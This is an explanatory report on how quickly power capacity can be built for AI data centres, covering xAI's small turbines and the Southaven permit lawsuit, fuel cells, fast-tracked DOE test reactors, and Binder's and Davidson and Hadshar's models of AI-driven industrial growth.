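The company therefore installed about as much capacity in ten months as a large combined-cycle plant, for which Brattle allows 50 months. If the 59 turbines supply all of the 900 megawatts, each provides about 15 megawatts. Machines of this size arrive largely assembled, and rental companies keep fleets of them. They have no steam system, so crews don't need to spend weeks blowing steam through pipes to clean them. Each turbine can also start generating as soon as it is ready, whereas a large plant may deliver no power until its main unit works.

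Small turbines burn more fuel than combined-cycle plants to generate the same amount of electricity. At an assumed efficiency of 36%, generating 900 megawatts takes 2,500 megawatts of gas, compared with 1,500 for a combined-cycle plant at 60%. At $4 per million British thermal units, the extra gas costs about $120 million a year if the plant runs continuously. The small turbines also emit two-thirds more carbon dioxide per unit of electricity.

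An AI company can easily justify that expense. Associated Press' *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (2026) gives the cost of the data centre as $20 billion. If the data centre loses its value over five years, each idle month costs about $333 million, which would pay for more than two and a half years of the extra fuel. The true figure is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than computer chips, but even at half that figure, waiting for an efficient turbine would cost more than it saves.

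### The permit dispute in Southaven

Under the Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application for a large new source of pollution. Installing the first 27 turbines took about five months. If the turbines needed permits, as the NAACP argues, waiting for approval could have more than doubled the time to first power. AI could speed up the application, but regulators would still need time to review it.

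The Justice Department asked the court in June 2026 to dismiss the pollution case against xAI, and Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. Within days the department filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the lawsuit, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

On 30 October the judge also rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which cites CNBC. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) reported on 1 November that the case is going ahead. The judge has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

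Fines alone might not deter a company in this position. The maximum civil penalty is about $124,000 a day for each violation. At one violation per turbine, fines for the 27 turbines in the complaint could reach $100 million a month, less than a third of the estimated cost of leaving the data centre idle. A court could count more violations, or order xAI to shut the turbines down, which would cost far more. Neighbours are exposed to the turbines' pollution. The plaintiffs say that xAI should have used the best available pollution controls, and Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the site are Black.

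### Engines and fuel cells

Data centre developers also buy reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a very large car engine, and fuel cells, which make electricity from gas chemically, without burning it. The figures below are typical, but individual models vary.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbine | 5–50 MW | 30–40% | High fuel use |
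| Reciprocating engine | 2–20 MW | 42–50% | Maintenance, nitrogen oxides, unburned methane |
| Solid oxide fuel cell | About 0.3 MW | 50–60% | Price, new cell stacks about every five years |
| Large combined-cycle plant | 400–1,400 MW | 60–64% | Years of waiting for the turbine |

In January 2026, Caterpillar announced an order for 2 gigawatts of gas engines for a data centre campus in West Virginia, with deliveries from September 2026 to August 2027. The first engines would arrive about eight months after the announcement and the last after about nineteen, whereas GE Vernova's order book implied a 56-month wait for a large turbine.

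Fuel cells can arrive even sooner. Bloom Energy, the main US supplier, said in 2025 that it had delivered a system to an Oracle data centre in 55 days, after promising 90. It advertises 50 megawatts in 90 days and 100 megawatts in 120 days. Fuel cells also emit very little nitrogen oxide, which can make air permits easier to get. In January 2026, the utility group American Electric Power disclosed a $2.65 billion purchase of Bloom fuel cells under an option for up to 900 megawatts. That is at least $2,900 per kilowatt for the equipment alone, while recent estimates for a whole combined-cycle plant are often between $2,000 and $2,500.

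Buying equipment that can be delivered sooner also makes AI more useful. In the worked example, faster paperwork saves 5.4 months when the equipment has a lead time of 48 months, and 21.6 months when the lead time is 12. Together, the shorter lead time and faster paperwork bring completion forward by 33.6 months. Smaller machines also need simpler foundations, which the example leaves out.

### Test reactors by the fourth of July

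In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to bring at least three advanced test reactors to criticality by 4 July 2026. That August the department selected 11 projects for a Reactor Pilot Program, in which developers seek safety approval from the department instead of the NRC. Four reactors met the deadline, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). One of them, Unity, was part of a separate programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026).

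| Reactor | Developer | First criticality in 2026 | Power at first criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Zero |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | Zero, later about 100 kW of heat |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Zero |
| Critical Test Reactor | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Zero |

The date for Unity comes from the Department of Energy (2026); World Nuclear News gives 1 July. At zero power, a reactor sustains a chain reaction but releases almost no heat, so the test confirms the physics of the core but does not show whether the plant can carry heat away or turn it into electricity.

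Oklo's Groves reactor in Texas followed after the deadline, less than a year into the project, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). The low-power reactor is meant to prepare for the production of medical and industrial isotopes. Deep Fission, another company in the programme, had by then completed only the first step of the approval process. Only three of the 11 selected projects met the deadline, so the quickest ones are not typical.

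Valar's site in Utah was empty nine months before its reactor went critical, according to Power Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). Military aircraft flew the reactor there in February 2026, the same month the department approved its preliminary safety analysis. Final approval came on 23 April, and the reactor went critical 56 days later. By comparison, the NRC's review of Long Mott's construction permit alone took 18 months.

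The nine months exclude much of the development. By August 2025, Valar had tested a full-scale, unfueled prototype under heat and pressure for five months. It also ran a separate test core at Los Alamos National Laboratory that November. Aalo's headline figure of less than eight months from groundbreaking also excludes earlier work. The company had broken ground for the larger Aalo-X project about ten months before its test reactor started.

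### How the rules changed

Much of the speed came from looser safety rules, after the Department of Energy rewrote its internal orders in the autumn and winter of 2025. OPB's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the new orders cut hundreds of pages of security requirements, loosened groundwater protections, reduced record-keeping and abolished at least one key safety role. When the department published the orders in February, Michigan Public (2026) counted 750 fewer pages than before.

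The department consulted the companies about the changes but not the public, and it exempted the reactors from environmental review, according to WHYY's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026). The department says the rules it cut were unnecessary and that safety has not suffered. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the industry's safety, says the changes discard decades of lessons. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company is not in the programme, thinks building small reactors will teach the industry more than another forty years of discussion.

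The lighter record-keeping reduces one possible source of delay. Missing inspection records delayed Vogtle 3 by months. But fewer records also give inspectors less evidence that the reactor matches its design. The risk from a fault is smaller in a reactor that produces almost no heat and accumulates few radioactive products, so experience with these rules is weak evidence of whether they would be adequate for a power plant.

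Political priority also shortened the waits between steps. Aalo's chief executive, Matt Loszak, said that a document might once have sat on an official's desk for five weeks before being signed, but that officials now signed the next day. If a project needed ten such signatures in sequence, this change would save almost a year. AI can't shorten these waits by drafting documents faster.

### What AI contributed

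Aalo is the best-documented user of AI among these developers, but its best-known figures are forecasts. According to Microsoft's *Aalo Atomics sees 92% cut in permit time with Azure* (2026), Aalo expects permitting to take four months instead of four years. The forecast saving of $80 million a year would come only once the company makes hundreds of reactors annually.

Microsoft also reports that its software now drafts the basis of a 2,000- to 3,000-page permit application in seconds, that Aalo produces environmental reports in hours instead of weeks, and that another tool cuts the human work of analysing purchase orders by 85%. Fast environmental reports can't explain much of the test reactor's schedule, because the department had exempted these reactors from environmental review. The purchasing tool may have helped more, but nobody has published how many days it saved.

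In its announcement of criticality, Aalo (2026) credits in-house manufacturing and government support, and mentions AI only in connection with the data centres it wants to supply. Oklo attributes its speed to cooperation between developers, suppliers and regulators. Valar emphasises building and testing hardware early. None of the three developers attributes a measurable part of its speed to AI, though AI may well have helped their engineers with calculations and documents.

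### From a test reactor to a power plant

Only Valar has publicly shown its reactor making electricity, and the amount was tiny. At a live event, staff powered a desktop computer from the reactor, Ward 250, through a thermoelectric generator, which turns heat into electricity without a turbine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startup activates nuclear microreactor live on stage*. The chief executive said the reactor was producing 100 kilowatts of heat. The article equates this with 37% of full power, while Power Magazine gives 100 kilowatts as the initial test rating. An AP1000 produces about 34,000 times as much heat.

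Aalo's plans also became more modest as the deadline approached. *Aalo's 2026 Plan* (Arafat, 2026), published in February, stated that the 30-megawatt (thermal) Aalo-X would go critical by 4 July and reach full power soon afterwards. The reactor that started on 4 July has a full-size core but runs at zero power. A separate reactor is due to generate 10 megawatts of electricity in 2027. In March 2026, Aalo chose Baker Hughes to supply its steam turbine, so the project now depends on delivering, installing and commissioning conventional equipment.

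Valar hopes to start test sales of power in 2027 and become fully commercial in 2028, according to PBS's *Energy Department says advanced nuclear reactor first to reach critical milestone*. Developers will need an NRC licence to sell commercial power, but the NRC has agreed to a much narrower review of designs the Energy Department has already approved, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*.

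Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* defends the programme as a way of building prototypes. It places the reactors at level 5 or 6, up from 3, on the 1-to-9 technology readiness scale that NASA developed. A full-scale plant proven in real conditions is at level 8. It argues that earlier nuclear projects went wrong by skipping the levels in between, so that problems appeared when they were most expensive to fix. Vogtle supports this argument. A prototype that exposes an unbuildable joint or a faulty pump could save a later commercial plant more time than the prototype took to build.

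### Which limits gave way

These builders saved time by leaving out the parts that take longest or replacing them with something smaller or more expensive, rather than by building an ordinary power plant faster.

| Case | Time and output | Limits removed | Means | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Reactor | 11.5 months, 250 MW of heat | Labour, outside review, waiting for the design | Wartime priority, spare capacity | No electricity, pollution |
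| xAI in Southaven | About 10 months, roughly 900 MW of electricity | Turbine queue, grid connection, waiting for permits | Small turbines beside the customer, installation before permits | Fuel, emissions, legal risk |
| Engines and fuel cells | About 2–19 months to delivery, up to 2 GW per order | Turbine queue, grid connection | Many small units | Higher equipment price or fuel use |
| Pilot reactors | 8–9 months, zero to about 100 kW of heat | NRC licensing, environmental review, large forgings | New federal rules, very small reactors | No electricity to sell, less scrutiny |

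AI-directed engineering could make this kind of substitution easier. Software could search the world for idle turbines, redesign a plant around the ones it found and prepare the permit application for the new design. Human engineers can do this too, but each redesign takes them months, so they usually choose one main machine early and wait for it. Large reactors in China ordinarily take about five years to build, which suggests how much work remains when a builder can't leave out the difficult parts.

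### Whether money could repeat this for many gigawatts

An AI company with enough money could probably copy what xAI did for a single data centre, but it is less clear whether many companies could do it at once.

Rental fleets are small. Solaris, which supplies turbines to xAI, expected in late 2025 to have about 2.2 gigawatts by early 2028, so one project the size of Southaven would take 40% of that. Bloom planned to be able to make 2 gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt project would take Bloom's entire output for five years. Customers ordered large gas turbines at a pace of almost 3 gigawatts a week in mid-2026, so if even a small share of those buyers switched to fuel cells, there would be another queue.

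But factories for small units can grow faster than foundries for turbine blades. Bloom put the cost of doubling its capacity from 1 to 2 gigawatts at about $100 million, which is tiny compared with the price of a data centre. If it doubled its output every year from 2 gigawatts in 2027, it would make 16 gigawatts in 2030 and 30 in total over the four years. That is optimistic, because its suppliers of ceramics and power electronics would have to keep up. On this path, fuel cells would add little before 2028 but could matter a great deal by 2030.

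Small reactors are further away. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 100 of Aalo's planned 10-megawatt reactors, and the company has yet to complete one. Radiant, another developer in the programme, has broken ground on a factory where it wants to make about 50 small reactors a year. Developers with enough money can build such factories, but they can't know how the first reactors will behave after a few years at full power until they have run them that long.

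Gas supply would limit the other routes even if equipment were plentiful. Ten gigawatts of small turbines at 36% efficiency would burn about 2.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly the capacity of a large interstate pipeline. A new pipeline takes about five years, so developers would have to spread the turbines along existing pipelines with spare capacity or put the data centres next to gas fields.

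## Growth models of an economy run by advanced AI

The fast builders avoided the turbine queue by buying other equipment, which works for only a few large projects at a time. Some growth theorists expect advanced AI to end such shortages. In their models, AI-run factories make the turbines, the robots that install them, and more factories. In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most.

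### Human workers directed by AI

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to speed up production before capable robots exist. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time, improve how factories run and coordinate people on large projects. Robots would later replace the workers and build more robots. Eventually, very small machines could double the supply of physical labour in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions.

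They estimate that AI direction of human workers could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers switch to manual work |

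The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. None of them comes from data on power plant construction.

Coaching individual workers helps least where crews spend most of the day waiting. At the older US reactor sites, only 25% of scheduled hours were productive, so a job with one hour of work took four. If coaching doubled the speed of the work but didn't reduce the waiting, the job would take three and a half hours. Output per worker would rise by 14%, compared with 100% if there were no waiting.

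Better organisation would achieve more at such a site. If AI cut the three hours of waiting to 20 minutes, the job would take 80 minutes, tripling output per worker. With coaching as well, the job would take 50 minutes, and output per worker would be 4.8 times the original. That is close to the sixfold gain Davidson and Hadshar get by multiplying the first two factors. However, few gas or solar sites have as much waiting to remove.

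The threefold figure for organisations is also open to dispute. Firms differ in their products, prices, locations and equipment, and good management can't copy all of these. Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity gap between US factories to things AI could supply, such as better management and education, and assumes a gain of 10% for industries outside manufacturing, including construction. The field studies of better work planning described earlier found gains of around 25%, but they measured labour productivity. Binder measures output per unit of all inputs, including machines and materials, which may explain part of the difference.

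Doubling the number of workers in the trades that power plants need most would take years, because those trades have long apprenticeships. Even with more workers, a second crew can't work in a room that is already full.

Even the full tenfold gain would do little for a gas plant that has to wait years for its turbine. If paperwork, civil works and erection in the earlier example all went ten times faster, a plant with a 48-month turbine lead time would be complete at month 55.6 instead of month 70, a saving of 21%. With a 12-month lead time, it would be complete at month 19.6 instead of month 58, a saving of 66%.

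AI would also direct workers in the turbine factories, but that wouldn't give the factories more furnaces. In estimating how fast factories could reproduce, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI control speeds up reproduction two to four times, and they consider a factor of six aggressive. If GE Vernova doubled its planned output from the start of 2027, its June 2026 backlog would clear in 34 months instead of 56, and if it quadrupled that output, in 21 months. Foundries would have to supply far more castings in either case.

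### Robots that build robots

There is a limit to how efficiently human crews can work, so further growth would have to come from robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how quickly robots and their factories could multiply. US manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so in principle they could reproduce that capital in two years. Factories that ran day and night under capable AI might do it in a year or less.

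The other estimate starts from a single robot that costs $100,000 to make. It works around the clock and is twice as productive as an average labourer, so its work is worth about $240,000 a year and it pays for itself in five months. But if the number of robots doubled every five months, their makers would need new factories within weeks, and a factory now takes one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect that building one that much faster would cost far more. After allowing for this and for cheap AI labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year.

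They draw a looser conclusion about the real world, where they expect the number of robots to take a few years to double at first, rather than months or decades. The most recent doubling took six years. Even annual doubling would take time to have much effect. Factories have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and growing from 100,000 to 100 million would take ten years.

Some economists who have modelled full automation agree that it would raise economic growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines did all production work, including making more machines.

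### How input-output tables give a maximum growth rate

Binder replaces these rough ratios with data on the whole US economy. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. One entry, for example, gives the value of the electricity that goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article for general readers, Leontief used it in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Binder's tables describe about 400 industries in 2017, and companion tables record the machines and buildings that each industry owns.

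A simplified economy with only one product, machines, shows how such data give a growth rate:

g = (1 − u − w) / k

For each dollar of output, u is the value of machines used up in production, w is the value of worn-out machines to replace, and k is the value of the machines needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If u is 0.5, w is 0.05 and k is 0.7, then 45 cents of each dollar are left for expansion, and dividing 0.45 by k gives a growth rate g of 0.64 a year. Output doubles in ln 2 / 0.64 years, or about 13 months.

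These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Binder's. The real calculation balances all the industries at once and finds the mix in which they can grow together at the highest rate. It initially assumes that machines do all the work, people consume nothing and production methods stay as they were in 2017. The table, with figures from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the result changes as Binder adds more realistic assumptions.

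| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| The same, with factories running around the clock | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Adding the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Adding costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Adding construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Adding consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

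The cost of robots may affect growth more than Binder suggests. The article states that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in the series the same increase lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 when factories run around the clock.

Other assumptions make the estimate understate growth. An economy with cheap robot labour could use more labour and less equipment, and could build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder thinks such changes could shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months without new technology. xAI made a similar trade-off when it chose small, inefficient turbines, accepting higher running costs to avoid waiting.

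### Why electricity would grow slowly at first

The US economy makes too little machinery to start growing at these rates. Machinery is 1.1% of its output but would be 17% in the mix of output that grows fastest, and primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%. AI-run firms would therefore spend much of the first few years making machine tools and metal for other factories.

Electricity generation would grow more slowly than machinery or metals. It is already a large part of the economy, so planners could not multiply it just by redirecting resources, and each additional unit of output requires a lot of equipment. Binder estimates that it would double in about four years and again about two years later. By the second doubling, the economy would have most of the machine-making capacity it lacked at the start.

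The four-year figure is sensitive to the assumptions. With factories running around the clock and no construction lag, the first doubling takes 2.4 years. With a half-year lag and 50% of output reinvested, it takes 4.3 years. With a one-year lag and 30% reinvested, it takes almost seven years.

The United States generates about 4,400 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 500 gigawatts on average. To double this in four years with gas plants that run almost continuously, developers would need about 125 gigawatts of new plants a year. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy can together deliver about 38 gigawatts a year worldwide.

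Solar power starts from a better position because factories worldwide can already make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year. If panels produced a quarter of their rated output on average, the same doubling would require 500 gigawatts of panels a year, along with enormous numbers of batteries and transformers.

### Fossil fuels compared with solar power

Binder also calculates each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of the industry's product as it takes to build that equipment. The calculation includes indirect uses, such as the electricity used to make the steel in a power plant. The economy's growth rate can't exceed one divided by the longest payback time.

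| | Today's mix of fuels | All-electric economy with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time for electricity generation | 0.08 years | 1.6 years |
| Maximum growth rate of the economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the economy | 7 months | 17 months |

These rates assume that factories run around the clock and that the economy no longer needs offices and other facilities for human workers. They leave out construction lags and consumption.

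The 20-fold gap between solar panels and gas plants overstates solar's disadvantage. Much of the energy for making steel or cement in today's economy comes from burning fuel directly, so it doesn't count as electricity, whereas all of it does in the all-electric economy. A larger share of the difference in growth rates is real, because a solar farm needs more equipment at the outset, while a gas plant spreads much of its cost over years of fuel purchases.

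A rapidly growing economy could not rely on fossil fuels for long. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would have catastrophic effects on the climate. If construction lags are ignored, switching to solar power with four-hour batteries would reduce the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year at projected 2030 costs. Switching to nuclear power would reduce it to 0.50.

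Better technology might remove this disadvantage. Binder has designed a solar power system in which the panels are thin plastic films that last only a year. The whole system, including batteries, a 1,000-kilometre power line and the factories that make everything, could double in about 16 days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls this the only public example its writers can think of in which someone works out a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI. The design assumes decades of engineering advances. For example, one of its battery catalysts would have to last a year but has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design is evidence that physics permits much faster growth in energy supply, but it doesn't help a developer choose equipment in 2026.

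### How construction lag slows growth

Construction lag is the time between committing resources to a plant or factory and getting output from it. Suppose an economy puts all of its output into new capital. Its growth is then

K′(t) = a × K(t − L)

K(t) is the capital in use at time t, K′(t) is the rate at which new capital comes into use, a is how much new capital each unit produces in a year, and L is the lag. Plants that open today were built with resources the economy produced L years ago, when it was smaller.

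If the economy grows at a steady rate r, then K(t) is proportional to e^(rt). Substituting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(rt) gives

r = a × e^(−rL)

Because r appears on both sides, it has to be found by trial and error. With a = 1 and L = 2, for example, r is 0.43 and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.43, or 1.6 years.

| Lag | Doubling time if a = 1 | Doubling time if a = 2 | First doubling if a = 1 |
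|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 years | 0.35 years | 0.69 years |
| 0.25 years | 0.85 years | 0.49 years | 1.1 years |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 3 years |
| 6 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years | 7 years |

The last column assumes that no projects are under way when the growth begins. With a two-year lag, no projects open for the first two years. The economy then adds capital at its original rate and has doubled in size after three years. The steady doubling time therefore overstates growth in the early years.

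When construction lags are long, faster construction speeds growth more than higher productivity does. With a six-year lag, doubling productivity reduces the economy's doubling time from 2.9 to 2.2 years, while halving the lag reduces it to 2.0. When the lag is only three months, higher productivity matters much more.

The lag is shorter than the full construction time because builders commit resources gradually. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the lag at about half the construction time, so a two-year lag corresponds to a four-year project. The economy in the table still doubles every 1.6 years, which it can do by starting more projects each year, even if none of them finishes any sooner. A forecast that electricity supply will double quickly therefore does not imply that individual plants will be built quickly.

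Lags also change the comparison between nuclear and solar power. A reactor that takes six years to build has a lag of about three years, and a solar farm that takes two has a lag of about one. With these lags and Binder's growth rates (0.50 for nuclear and 0.45 for solar), the formula gives doubling times of 2.9 years with nuclear power and 2.1 with solar. This calculation exaggerates the difference because it applies the plant's lag to the whole economy, but solar would probably keep some advantage.

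### What Binder assumes about construction times

For the later calculations, Binder gives each industry its own lag, based on how long people now take to build or make its products. A second set of lags describes an economy run by advanced AI, with four main assumptions:

- Permits and other administrative steps take no time.
- Every physical step takes as long as the fastest demonstrated example, with robots working around the clock and factories making large sections in advance.
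- Steps with a physical minimum, such as the hardening of concrete, still take that minimum.
- Order queues don't count. A large transformer takes three months, the time the factory spends making it, even though customers wait years.

Binder generally cuts commissioning times to about a third, which looks reasonable for power plants. The six months in the gas plant example would become two, which the physical and contractual minimums allow if nothing needs repair.

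Removing all regulatory time is a much stronger assumption. It goes beyond the Energy Department's pilot programme, which involved small reactors and still required the department to approve their safety. Removing it for a large reactor near a city would require a political decision as well as better software.

The best-known benchmark for fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports took 168 days to build. Binder expects robot crews to complete factories in three to six months, giving lags of two to three. The Shanghai factory shows that people can put up a very large industrial building in that time. However, Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars at the end of December, so it took about twice as long to deliver cars as to construct the building.

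A car factory is also easier to build quickly than most power plants. Its floor is open, so many crews can install machines side by side, and suppliers can deliver them in manageable pieces. A combined-cycle plant depends on a few very large machines and on steam pipes that crews must weld, test and clean. A solar farm or a row of small turbines is more like the Shanghai factory. The fastest reactor projects in China still take around five years, ten times as long as the benchmark.

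### Whether to count the order queues

Binder has a good reason to leave queues out of the long-run growth rate. A queue forms when demand grows faster than factories can expand. If every industry grew at the same rate, as in the fastest-growing mix, orders and output would stay in balance. Binder's model of the first years also limits each industry to what its existing equipment can produce. The model's slow early growth in electricity therefore already reflects shortages of machinery, and adding today's waiting times would count some of those shortages twice.

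The model still understates the shortages because it divides the economy into only 71 industries. It groups all machinery into one industry, so spare capacity for farm machines can become capacity for turbines, even though a real tractor assembly line can't cast turbine blades. Binder has acknowledged a similar problem with computer chips, where a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

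The model also has a planner who directs output to its most productive use. In reality, GE Vernova's customers hold contracts and reservations. A new buyer can't take their turbines just because its plant would contribute more to growth.

By a rough calculation, if GE Vernova's factories doubled their output every year, starting from 20 gigawatts a year, they would clear the 116 gigawatts already in the queue in about 28 months, half the 56 months that current expansion plans imply. If everything else in the gas plant example were nearly instant and commissioning took two months, the plant would open after about two and a half years. Waiting in queues would therefore still take up most of the schedule for the first plants in an industrial boom, although queues would matter less with each later doubling.

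Higher prices could speed up the expansion of turbine manufacturing. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimates that the three largest manufacturers will sell about 100 gigawatts of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and that they invest about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If AI companies paid twice the price, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is about 7% of a data centre's cost, so doubling its price would add about 7% to the total.

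A factory with more money and better planning can still be delayed by its suppliers. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* considers a scenario in which AI does all the engineering and planning but humanoid robots do not yet exist. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, can produce about 65 of them a year. Its specialised suppliers would still need time to grind the optics, and its own staff would need months to assemble and calibrate each machine. Turbine manufacturers similarly depend on a small number of foundries and forges.

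### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting organisations to adopt it, which takes longest. They argue that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that large economic effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

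The power industry's record is mixed. In March 2026 most of the NRC's uses of AI were still pilots, which fits the argument that adoption will be slow. But the Energy Department rewrote its reactor safety rules within months after the president set a deadline, and xAI didn't wait for air permits. Adoption is likely to be slowest for large reactors and fastest for equipment that private companies install for their own use.

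Binder replies that slow adoption would delay rapid growth but not prevent it. AI that can do any job would be more like new skilled workers than a new kind of machine, so firms would have to reorganise less to use it. Generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. Binder adds that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair answer about growth over the century, but a delay of a few years could be longer than the time it takes to build a power plant.

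### Limited returns to intelligence

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up science greatly but argues that extra intelligence helps less and less once something else is scarce. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the argument, lists five limits: experiments take time, some problems need data that nobody has yet, some systems are too complex to predict, people may refuse or have to stay involved, and physical laws can't be broken.

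Power plants face all five limits. For example, long trials of new turbines and court challenges to permits would take time however clever the AI was.

These limits weaken Davidson and Hadshar's first stage more than Binder's calculation. In that stage, humans do the physical work and AI contributes only better planning, so output stops rising once the planning is good enough. Binder's economy grows because it has more workers and machines, and it would grow even if the AI were no cleverer than a competent person and invented nothing. Amodei's argument applies to Binder's calculation mainly through the length of individual steps, which Binder's lags partly cover. Builders can also get around some limits, as xAI did by using smaller turbines.

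### Tasks that stay with people

Economists often expect growth to depend on the tasks AI can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks weak links. In their preliminary analysis of US data, machines have improved much faster than human workers, so the economy gains when machines take over a task. But if every product also needs some human work, that work increasingly limits total output.

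Under the formula used earlier for construction schedules, output can rise at most twentyfold if AI makes 95% of the work almost instant and leaves the other 5% unchanged. Binder uses the same figure to argue that weak links would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Binder expects that someone would have automated the last tasks by then.

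This works only if workers can change jobs quickly. Suppose robots could do everything on a power plant site except the electrical work. To double the number of US electricians in four years, employers would have to recruit about 205,000 extra people a year, two and a half times the number of openings now projected. Most of the recruits would still be apprentices after four years. AI guidance might let them do more work earlier, but licensing rules would have to change as well.

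Some weak links are small groups of experts, such as the specialists who tune a particular turbine or the reviewers who understand an unusual reactor. A shortage of a few hundred of these experts could delay many plants without showing up in national employment figures. It should be easier to solve than a larger one, because AI could learn much of what these experts know.

### Regulation and competition

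Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could raise growth about tenfold, including production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, slow automation, and regulation. A government could, for example, forbid robot factories or require so many approvals that they expand no faster than ordinary ones.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but doubts that regulation could stop it. If one US state banned the factories, investors would build them in another. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. In an interview summarised by Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Hadshar's note, Binder also argues that competition makes such restraint unstable.

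Federal law applies in every state, so moving a project to another state doesn't remove every legal obstacle. The lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi is an example. Competition between countries also works too slowly to help most individual projects, since a town can reject a solar farm this year even if national leaders fear falling behind ten years from now.

Binder's other replies are stronger. Haircuts and childcare may become very expensive compared with factory goods, but that wouldn't stop factories from making more machines. New ideas may become harder to find, but the calculation doesn't depend on new ideas.

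### Possibility, likelihood and dates

Binder's calculations are good evidence that known production methods would allow very fast growth if machines could do all the work. Anyone who thinks this is physically impossible has to show which industry in the tables could not keep up. The calculations don't show how likely machines are to become able to do all the work, or how likely governments and owners are to reinvest most of the output. When reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Vasco Grilo similarly argued that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about its likelihood.

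Binder's four years begin only when AI can direct machines to do any kind of work and investors start building those machines. Today's robots are far from able to do every kind of work, especially electrical work. In August 2026, Binder wrote that AI systems were not close to doing everything a skilled employee can, and reported failing to automate even a researcher's job. AI has been improving quickly, so the four years could begin a few years from now or much later.

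The date matters for anyone deciding whether to build now. If a developer starts the 70-month gas plant from the earlier example in January 2027, it will open in late 2032. If AI capable of all human work arrives at the start of 2030 and Binder's estimate is right, US electricity generation would double by about 2034. When the boom began, the developer's foundations would be half a year from completion and its turbine a year and a half from delivery. AI could still shorten erection and commissioning, and perhaps the end of the wait for the turbine. A developer who waited until 2030 to use AI might have to join a longer queue, because the boom would bring in many other buyers before the factories could expand.
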